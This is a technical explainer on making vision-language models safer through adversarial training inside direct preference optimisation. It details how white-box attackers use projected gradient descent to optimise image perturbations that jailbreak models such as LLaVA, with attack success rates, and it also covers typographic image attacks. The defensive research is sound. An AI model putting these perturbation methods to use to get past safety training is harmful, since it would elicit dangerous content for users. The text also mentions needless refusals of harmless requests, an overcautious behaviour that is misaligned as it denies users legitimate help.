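# Adversarial training inside preference optimisation for the safety of vision-language models

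## What the training has to defend against, and the methods it combines

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and the training works reasonably well on plain requests. It works much less well when the request comes with an image whose pixels an attacker has adjusted, using the model's own weights, to make a refusal unlikely. Adversarial training inside preference optimisation is an attempt to fix this weakness. During safety training, the developer repeatedly runs the same kind of attack on the model and trains it to favour a refusal over a harmful answer while the altered image is present. The technique combines adversarial training, which comes from research on image classifiers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of aligning language models.

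### From pixels to tokens

Many open vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA, a family of open models common in attack and defence experiments, has about the simplest version of this design. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced it, puts the whole step in one line:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image and $g$ is the encoder, a pretrained network from the CLIP family that turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $Z_v$. The trainable matrix $W$ maps each vector into the language model's word embedding space, producing the visual tokens $H_v$. The language model processes these tokens as extra context in front of the typed prompt, so, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out, the transformer itself needs no change.

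LLaVA-1.5, the model behind many of the numbers on this subject, keeps the same overall design but replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and raises the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). The encoder cuts the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, which gives the 576 visual tokens per image that *Script* (2025) reports.

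Two properties of this pipeline matter for security. A visual token can be anywhere in the embedding space, including at points that match no word, whereas a typed prompt can only contain embeddings from a fixed vocabulary. Every operation between the pixels and the output probabilities is also differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the probability of a given answer.

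It is unclear whether models that use more visual tokens are easier to attack. In their February 2025 preprint, *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues chose to test on LLaVA partly because it can turn one image into as many as 2,880 tokens, which might leave it more exposed. But when they later optimised a separate image for each harmful request, the attacks succeeded 48.5% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 before any safety tuning, compared with 84.0% on LLaVA-1.5, even though LLaVA-1.6 splits images into tiles and so produces more tokens. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of token count.

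### Why safety training in text carries over only partly

The language model inside a vision-language model has often already had safety training, but on text. Adding the image encoder weakens the effect of that training. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) attributes the loss to a shift in the model's internal representations. Inputs that combine an image with text land away from the region that text-only inputs occupy, which is where the model learned to refuse. In that paper, moving the representations back while the model is running, with no further training, restores much of the lost refusal behaviour, which is fairly good evidence that the network still had the ability to refuse.

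*MMAligner* (2026) also examines whether the safety mechanism is missing for multimodal inputs or bypassed, and concludes from the geometry of the representations that it is present but inactive. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) investigates where the shift comes from. It finds that, among several open models, those whose image and text embeddings are further apart respond unsafely to harmful prompts more often. This distance appears during pretraining and persists after fine-tuning. A correlation over a handful of models can't show that the distance causes the unsafe answers, since the models also differ in data and training.

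If the mechanism is intact but inactive, a modest amount of safety training on images should reactivate it, and for many ordinary harmful images it does (see the figures below). Images that an attacker computes specifically to keep the mechanism inactive are harder to defend against.

### Black-box and white-box attacks

Weng and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker has access to. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and makes an image by ordinary means, such as drawing a harmful request as text in a picture or producing a harmful scene with an image generator like Stable Diffusion. FigStep, an attack that *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes, draws the request as text. Both the encoder and a person looking at the picture can read the drawn words, but safety training that dealt with typed words does not stop them.

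In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker picks a target output, such as the opening of a compliant answer, computes the gradient of its probability with respect to the image's pixels, and changes the pixels to raise that probability. The resulting image may look like static or like a normal photograph with faint noise. Open-weight models are exposed to this attack because attackers can download their weights.

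This division is slightly too simple, because attackers without gradients can still optimise an image, either by querying the target many times or by attacking a different model and reusing the image on the target. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) make this point in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box. The black-box tests of Weng and colleagues use composed images and jailbreak prompts but no optimised images, so a good score on them doesn't show robustness to transferred perturbations.

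Researchers usually limit how far an attacker may move the pixels. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, the limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which means that no single colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each one to move by at most four steps, too little for most people to notice. Other norms are possible (an $L_0$ bound, for example, limits how many values may change at all). The budget is a modelling choice and not a fact about attackers. Someone who is jailbreaking a model on a private machine has nobody to hide the noise from.

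*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual explanation for why attackers target the image instead of searching for a better prompt: images are continuous and high-dimensional, while text is discrete. A 336 by 336 colour image has 338,688 values, and an attacker can raise or lower each one slightly. With text, the gradient may indicate a useful direction in embedding space, but there is generally no token in that direction, so the attacker has to try substitutions.

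The early experiments fit this account. Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the text optimisers of the time missed harmful prompts that brute force could find, while perturbed images easily made multimodal models misbehave. They correctly guessed that better text attacks would come, and Weng and colleagues cite several in which optimised prompts get past a language model's safeguards. Text and image attacks now differ largely in how much computation they need. This matters to the defender too, because adversarial training runs the attack throughout training. Weng and colleagues give the computation needed to search over tokens as one reason they don't do so during training.

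### Adversarial training as two nested loops

The formulation that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on inputs $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary alter each input first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

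$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within the budget. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and searches $S$ for the perturbation that hurts the model most. This search is an attack, usually run with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one. The outer loop keeps that perturbation fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. The inner loop starts again at the next update, against the new weights, so that learning to resist one fixed set of bad images isn't enough.

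The formula is attractive because it guarantees that no perturbation in $S$ can do damage if the inner loop finds the true maximum and the loss there is small. In practice PGD finds a local maximum, so the guarantee depends on how close the loss there is to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attackers wouldn't do much better. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside $S$.

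Their best network kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) against the strongest white-box attacks they tried. Robust networks needed considerably more capacity than networks that only had to classify clean images.

Unlike a ten-class classifier, a vision-language model outputs text, and no single label defines the correct output. To use the two loops for safety, the developer has to choose a loss for the inner loop to increase and the outer loop to reduce. One option is to use preference data, which pairs a preferred response to each harmful request, usually a refusal, with a rejected response, usually a harmful answer. DPO turns each pair into a loss.

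### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method in which developers first fit a reward model to human judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Write $x$ for the input (here an image together with text), $y$ for a response, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before preference training. The objective is

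$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term favours high reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to reach the optimum of this objective without fitting a reward model.

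The first step is to solve for the best $\pi$. For a fixed $x$, the objective rearranges into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best model is $\pi_r$: the reference, reweighted towards responses with high reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible response. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

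$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Put the expression for the reward into this, and the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. It cancels. The unknown sum is gone. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio between the probability of a response under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and its probability under the reference. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences then gives the DPO loss:

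$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. The cancellation needs both responses to answer the same $x$. In ordinary DPO they always do, but once training begins to alter images this becomes something to check.

A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from its reference, and a large one keeps it close. At the start of training the two are identical, so both ratios are one and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the refusal by 10 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket equals 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13, leaving little to reduce. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same change gives a bracket of 0.2 and a loss of about 0.60, so most of the loss remains. The gradient also puts more weight on pairs that the model currently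 ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### What ordinary safety tuning leaves open

Standard DPO on images of harmful requests is already a form of safety training, so the case for adding an adversary depends on how often attacks still succeed after it. Weng and colleagues measured this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They compared the original model with a version trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce safe responses, and another trained by DPO. The figures are attack success rates, the share of attacked requests for which a classifier judged the model's response harmful.

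| Attack | Attacker's access | Original model | Supervised tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image optimised for each request | white-box | 84.0% | 76.0% | 33.0% |
| One optimised image for all requests | white-box | 64.5% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Jailbreak prompt drawn in the image | black-box | 22.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Composed images from existing jailbreak benchmarks | black-box | 55.1% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
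| Jailbreak prompt in text, with a related image | black-box | 42.0% | 27.1% | 9.6% |

The contrast between the first and third rows motivates adversarial training. Supervised tuning and DPO both nearly eliminate the typographic attack. Supervised tuning barely helps against an image computed for the particular request, where the attack still succeeds on 152 of 200 requests, down from 168. DPO does much better, but the attack still succeeds on one request in three.

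In the other rows, supervised tuning removes about 70% of the successes of the universal image, a white-box attack, but only about 35% of the successes of text jailbreak prompts, a black-box attack. This contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary tuning is weaker against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, although the results for the per-request attack clearly support it. Familiarity may explain part of this, since the safety data that Weng and colleagues built for fine-tuning includes typographic images but no optimised ones. The size of the gap also depends on the model. On Qwen2-VL-7B, a different open model, plain DPO reduces the per-request attack's success rate from 30.0% to 6.0%, which leaves much less for an adversarial method to fix.

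### Two methods with nearly the same name

Adversary-aware DPO (Weng and colleagues) computes images that make the harmful answer more likely. It uses them first to train the reference model to refuse under attack, and then in the DPO loss. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains only the image encoder, so that the model favours its description of a clean image over the misleading description it gives of a perturbed copy.

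Two of the methods have easily confused abbreviations but address different failures. Weng and colleagues shorten Adversary-aware DPO to ADPO, which differs from AdPO only in the case of one letter, and the title page of the AdPO paper is set in capitals, so the two names look the same there. Adversary-aware DPO trains the model to refuse a harmful request when the image is hostile. AdPO trains it to understand an image correctly when someone has tampered with it, and its training pairs contain no harmful requests. A model could describe a perturbed photograph correctly and still comply with a dangerous request about it, so AdPO's robustness figures are not evidence that a model will refuse such requests.

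## Choosing the preferred and rejected responses

In ordinary DPO, the rejected response is simply the text that the loss pushes down. Adversarial training gives it a second use, because the attack needs a target. For each harmful pair, Weng and colleagues look for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_I + \delta,\; x_T)$$

where $x_I$ is the image, $x_T$ the typed request and $y_l$ the rejected response. The inner loop makes that exact text more likely, and the outer loop makes it less likely relative to the preferred response. So the choice of rejected response decides which failure the model learns to resist: harmful compliance here, misread images in AdPO. (Which copy of the image goes with each response is a separate decision, and part of writing the loss.)

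### Narrow rejected answers

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and each term takes the earlier tokens as given:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x,\; y_{l,<t})$$

Suppose a rejected answer begins with "Sure" and continues for 200 words. After a harmful request, a safety-tuned model gives "Sure" a very low probability. The later words are more probable because the model predicts them from a text in which it has already agreed to help. Much of what the attack can gain therefore comes from making the first few words more likely. If every rejected answer opens the same way, the attack will keep finding images that produce that opening.

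Weng and colleagues' diagram shows a pair of this form, in which the request is to determine a person's religious beliefs and the rejected answer starts with "Sure,". They don't say who or what wrote the rejected answers in their data or how varied the answers are, which makes the method harder to reproduce. If the model trains against only one stock opening, it could remain vulnerable to images that make it start with a heading or a line of fiction, or refuse and then answer anyway. A test attack that also aims for "Sure," would not reveal this weakness.

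Work on text-only models suggests that the worry is reasonable. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO-trained models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. The paper's alternative combines refusal training with removing harmful knowledge, and one version puts extra weight on tokens that signal a turn towards refusal, such as "However". The gains are largest against attacks that add a suffix to the prompt and against prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Training a model only to avoid compliant openings gives it no practice at recovering when an attacker supplies one.

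A developer can get more varied rejected answers by attacking the target model and collecting its outputs when it fails, much as AdPO collects misleading descriptions. A judge then has to confirm that each output is harmful, because a perturbed image can also produce nonsense.

### Two hundred pairs, or a hundred thousand

Weng and colleagues use only 200 harmful image-text pairs. Eighty come from the multimodal part of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Another 40 are text prompts from HarmBench's adversarial-training set, each paired with a blank image. The researchers made the last 80 from the same set by drawing text into images or generating pictures with Stable Diffusion. Rendering each of those 40 prompts in both ways would give exactly 80 pairs, so there may be only 120 distinct requests, though the researchers don't confirm this.

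The reference model also trains on 500 ordinary examples from LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of about 150,000 instructions about images. Each example has one good answer and no rejected one. A separate term in the training objective keeps these good answers likely.

All of the harmful data and the 200 requests in each white-box test derive from HarmBench, and the classifier that marks the answers also comes from it. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence about kinds of harm that the benchmark leaves out.

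In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a preference dataset of 100,788 examples, 93,258 of them for training. They searched a public image collection for pictures matching 53 subcategories of harm. For each picture, Google's Gemini models wrote an easy question, a harder question and a provocative statement. The researchers had to jailbreak Gemini to get the harder questions. Twelve vision-language models supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V then chose the better of two answers, based on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and repeated the comparison with the order swapped. Its choices agreed with human annotators' on 94% to 98% of the pairs checked, depending on the type of prompt.

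The double criterion gives ordinary DPO useful information, but it complicates adversarial training. An automatic safety classifier flags only 42.2% of SPA-VL's rejected answers as unsafe, along with 11.7% of the chosen ones. Many rejected answers lost because they were less helpful. On such a pair, the inner attack would search for an image that makes the model give a harmless but poor answer, which is not a jailbreak. Where the chosen answer is unsafe, the outer loop would train the model to prefer a harmful response under attack.

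The remedy is to keep only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Based on SPA-VL's percentages, about 28,000 to 39,000 training pairs would remain. That is still far more than Weng and colleagues used, and each pair would need its own attack.

A developer may not need so many pairs. Weng and colleagues' 200 pairs were enough for plain DPO to stop most attacks with composed images on LLaVA-1.5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same base model with DPO on samples of different sizes, then tested it on harmful text requests ending in a fixed instruction to begin the answer with agreement. Those attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time after training on 100 pairs, 96.7% after 1,000, 40.0% after 5,000, 6.5% after 10,000 and never after 30,000. The tests differ, and Weng and colleagues went through their data ten times. Their pairs, which set one fixed refusal against a harmful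 answer, were also plausibly easier to learn from than Zhang, Chen and colleagues' mixture of safety and helpfulness judgements.

The source of the answers also matters. The same attack succeeded 65.4% of the time after training on about 10,000 pairs from the three safest models, 60.8% with pairs from the five least safe, 35.0% with pairs from five models of mixed safety, and 6.5% with pairs from all twelve. The number of models varies along with their safety, which makes the two effects hard to separate, but the two groups of five support the view that training needs both good and bad answers. None of these tests used an optimised image.

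### A fixed refusal or a reasoned response

For most of their experiments, Weng and colleagues used "Sorry, I can't do that" as the preferred response to every harmful request. This response takes no effort to write and makes the desired behaviour clear. But it doesn't mention the image or the request, so the model can learn to output it for anything that resembles the training data. Weng and colleagues found that it led to needless refusals of harmless or ambiguous inputs.

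Weng and colleagues also tried safety responses that include reasons, written by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model. To predict a response that explains why a request is dangerous, the model being trained has to represent which part of the request is dangerous, and this should help it recognise requests that have no dangerous part. They believe that the model internalises the reasons. On their benchmarks, the model trained on these responses recovers much of the lost usefulness, which is consistent with their explanation, but the benchmarks measure only the model's outputs.

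The researchers list dependence on a stronger model as a limitation and suggest that models might refine their own responses instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give another reason to try this in *More is Less*. They trained six text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs from different sources, using the same 10,000 prompts each time. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the resulting models were among the least safe on AdvBench, a set of harmful text requests. The safest models were trained on pairs of their own answers, with a reward model picking the better one.

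With GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style and learned little about safety. Standard capability benchmarks did not reveal the problem, because scores were nearly identical across data sources.

This doesn't fully agree with the results for vision-language models. A single fixed refusal is even easier to recognise by its style than GPT-4o's prose, yet adversary-aware DPO reached an attack success rate of 0.5% against per-request images on LLaVA-1.5 with either kind of preferred response. The inner attack may stop the loss from collapsing so quickly, but Weng and colleagues don't report loss curves that would show whether it does. Until someone reports them, it is probably safer to have the target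 model write its own reasoned refusals and filter them with a judge.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while the model becomes less likely to give the preferred one. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss fell to about 0.13 as the refusal gained 10 in log-probability and the harmful answer lost 10. It would fall just as far if the refusal lost 5 and the harmful answer lost 25, although the refusal would then be about 150 times less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may or may not be harmless. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the imbalance partly to the logarithm being steepest near zero, which can let the rejected response dominate training.

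Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can shift probability towards answers with the opposite meaning to the preferred one. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". On OLMo-1B, a small open language model, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. The update favours tokens whose vectors align with the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because the two words are close in meaning, subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

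DPO can also make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often when it is meant to do the opposite. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from a model that already had some safety training, then used DPO to try to increase refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was training the model to make one refusal less likely relative to the other.

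To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ for the model's internal vectors at each position of the preferred and rejected responses. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^l_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, groups with higher scores always produced more displacement. The number of edits between the two texts didn't predict displacement. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred answer also prevented it, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering. Pairs with clearly distinct responses, taken from a human-labelled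 set, caused no displacement.

Pairing a refusal with a harmful answer should therefore be one of the safer combinations, except possibly when the refusal is very short. If every inner product in the formula were the same positive number $c$, a preferred response of $m$ tokens and a rejected one of $n$ would score $cm(n-m)$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. "Sorry, I can't do that." is much shorter than most harmful answers. Razin and colleagues adjusted for length when filtering to avoid selecting pairs by length, so it remains unclear how much the raw score matters here.

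Longer, reasoned refusals have a different weakness. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found displacement in InternVL3, a family of vision-language models, after DPO on general visual tasks. They attribute it partly to words that both responses share, such as the names of objects in the picture, because lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of those words in the preferred one. A reasoned refusal that starts by describing the image may share words with a harmful answer in this way. Their solution shrinks the rejected response's term in the loss once the gap between the responses reaches a target that grows with their length.

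Researchers are still working on the problem in text models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the preferred and rejected responses both losing probability in a 410-million-parameter model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier reports of the effect and looks for a mathematical condition that would prevent it.

None of these studies measures displacement on adversarial images. The closest evidence comes from Weng and colleagues, who tested a baseline that directly minimised the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the preferred one under attack. They say that this made training unstable and degraded the text, because the model could reduce the loss by making all its outputs improbable. They credit DPO's reference model with preventing this, but Razin and colleagues' results show that a reference model does not always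 prevent it. A developer can check for displacement with little extra computation by recording the refusal's log-probability on clean and attacked images throughout training.

### Rejected answers that are too easy

A rejected answer can also be so unlikely that lowering its probability further teaches the model nothing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026), call such answers easy negatives. DPO already reduces the gradient as the gap between the responses grows, but they argue that the gradient is still too large for moderately easy cases. In what they call the squeezing effect, those updates take probability from the unlikely answer and concentrate it on whatever the model already favours, which makes the model overconfident.

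Their method multiplies the rejected term by a "cooling weight":

$$w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - w_c\, \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level below which an answer counts as easy, and $\tau$ controls how gradually the weight changes. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 1$, an answer averaging −2 keeps 73% of its weight and one averaging −6 keeps about 5%. The researchers also made their rejected answers harder by having GPT-4o change a small detail in a correct caption, such as the colour of a sweater.

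On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, compared with 136.9 for plain DPO. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the score by only 1.1 points, but putting extremely easy negatives back into training lowered it by 5.2. Filtering the data therefore seems to matter more than the exact weighting.

For safety data, this advice appears to conflict with that of Razin and colleagues, since a near-miss negative is designed to resemble the preferred answer. The two are compatible if "hard" means likely under the current model. A harmful answer that the model almost gives is hard, but it means the opposite of a refusal. A second refusal with slightly different wording is also hard, and rejected answers of this kind made Llama refuse less.

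The inner attack should make negatives harder automatically, because it raises the probability of the rejected answer before each update. But a developer who adds a cooling weight would have to compute it on the attacked image. A safety-tuned model gives the harmful answer a tiny probability on the clean image, so a weight computed there would remove the training signal where the attacker is strongest. Huang and colleagues' scaling could cause the same problem.

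No one appears to have tested this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues evaluated captioning and general visual understanding, without safety data or attacks. The closest evidence is still the text-only study by Wang and colleagues, in which training on pairs that were too easy to tell apart produced unsafe models.

### Two requests, worked through

The same photograph of cleaning products in a cupboard can accompany both a harmful request and a harmless one that sounds similar, so the model can't tell the requests apart by the image.

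| | Harmful request | Borderline harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "How do I combine these to make a gas that would hurt someone?" | "Which of these should I never mix?" |
| Preferred response, fixed | "Sorry, I can't do that." | None, since the request needs a real answer |
| Preferred response, reasoned | "You're asking how to hurt someone with these products, so I won't help. If anyone has breathed in fumes, get them into fresh air and call emergency services." | "Never mix the bleach with the descaler, because together they give off a poisonous gas. Use one at a time and keep the room aired." |
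| Rejected response | An answer that agrees, picks out products and gives amounts and steps | "I can't discuss dangerous chemicals." |
| What the inner attack makes more likely | Harmful instructions | A needless refusal |

For the first pair, the developer attacks the current model with this request and samples several answers. A judge discards any that are incoherent or harmless. From the rest, the developer keeps a few with different openings and uses each as the rejected response in a separate pair, so that the attack doesn't always aim for the same first word. The preferred response must not contain the dangerous details.

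The second pair is an addition to the method of Weng and colleagues, whose 500 ordinary examples train the model to give good answers but include no refusals for the loss to make less likely. If the developer runs the attack on this pair too, the model also learns to answer when an image has been altered to make it refuse. Leaving the image clean saves the computation the attack would need and still teaches the model to distinguish the two requests.

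The needless refusal should be worded differently from the refusal preferred in the harmful pair. Razin and colleagues show that a preferred response loses more probability if the same text appears elsewhere in the data as a rejected one, so using "Sorry, I can't do that." for both would weaken the refusal that the harmful pair is meant to strengthen. Differently worded refusals with similar meanings may still interfere with each other, so the developer should check the refusal rate on harmful requests again after adding the borderline pairs.

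## Computing the worst-case perturbation during training

After choosing the response pairs, the developer must decide how the inner loop searches for perturbations. A thorough search makes training slow, but a weak one fails to train the model on the images a patient attacker would find.

### One step at a time

Weng and colleagues use PGD to raise the log-probability of the rejected response. Each step has the form

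$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\Delta\big(\delta_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{\delta} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_I + \delta_t,\; x_T)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi_\Delta$ is the projection that returns the result to that set. (The formula printed in their paper adds the step to the image and calls the result the perturbation. Here $\delta$ means the perturbation throughout.)

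To take a step, the developer runs the model on the perturbed image, the typed request and the whole rejected response, and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Backpropagation carries the gradient of that sum through the language model, the connector and the encoder to the pixels. The developer then raises each pixel value by $\alpha$ if its gradient is positive and lowers it by $\alpha$ if its gradient is negative, regardless of the gradient's size.

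Using only the gradient's sign suits a limit on how much each image value can change. If the log-probability is roughly linear near the current image, a change $\delta$ raises it by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and is as big as the limit allows. The small gains add up. If each of the 338,688 values in a 336 by 336 image changes the log-probability by 0.00002 per brightness level, moving all of them four levels in the right direction adds about 27, which makes the harmful answer hundreds of billions of times more likely.

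The projection consists of two clips. One keeps each change between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the other keeps the resulting pixel value within the valid range. Here are three pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 2:

| | Starts at 120 | Starts at 254 | Starts at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | gradient positive: 122 | gradient positive: 256, clipped to 255 | gradient negative: 58 |
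| Step 2 | gradient positive: 124 | gradient positive: stays at 255 | gradient negative: 56 |
| Step 3 | gradient positive: 126, clipped to 124 | gradient positive: stays at 255 | gradient positive: 58 |

The value that starts at 120 uses up its budget in two steps. At step 3 its gradient still points upwards, but the projection holds the value at 124, where it will stay until the gradient changes sign. The value that starts at 254 can move only one level before it reaches the maximum of 255. The value that starts at 60 turns back at step 3 because changes in the other pixels have changed its gradient.

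Training code has to clip the perturbation on raw pixel values. Models normalise an image before encoding it, and CLIP encoders divide by a standard deviation of about 0.27 on the 0 to 1 scale. Code that applies a budget of 4/255 after this division allows a change of only about 1/255 in the image itself, so the model trains against a much weaker attack than the developer intended.

The loop normally stops after a fixed number of steps. Liu and colleagues use ten steps with a budget of 2/255 for AdPO. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) also uses ten, on text-only models. The step size has to suit the number of steps. With ten steps and a budget of 2/255, an unchanged pixel value needs steps of at least 0.2/255 to reach its limit, and a value at one limit needs steps of at least 0.4/255 to reach the other. Sign steps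 can also overshoot, so keeping the best perturbation found is better than keeping the last one. To check whether ten steps are enough, a developer can run a few pairs for 100 steps and see how much further the harmful answer's log-probability rises.

Weng and colleagues' paper doesn't give the budget, the step size or the number of steps, so readers can't tell from the paper alone how strong the training attack was. The $\alpha$ of 30 listed for LLaVA-1.5 in the hyperparameter table is the weight on the loss for ordinary examples, which has the same symbol as the step size. The paper links to a code repository, where anyone who wants to reproduce the results will have to look for the settings.

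### What the attack should maximise

In image classification, the inner loop usually makes the correct label less likely and accepts any wrong label. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that attacks on language models aim to produce a particular harmful continuation. Weng and colleagues chose an objective that fits this aim.

However, it isn't the exact inner problem for the loss that adversary-aware DPO minimises. In that loss, the reference model sees the clean image, so its log-probabilities don't depend on $\delta$. Writing $c$ for the reference model's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

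$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_I + \delta, x_T) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_I + \delta, x_T) - c\big]\Big)$$

This loss rises whenever the bracket falls. The perturbation that maximises it is therefore

$$\arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_I + \delta, x_T) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_I + \delta, x_T)\big]$$

Both $\beta$ and $c$ drop out, leaving the objective of Weng and colleagues with the log-probability of the preferred response subtracted, a term their attack does not include.

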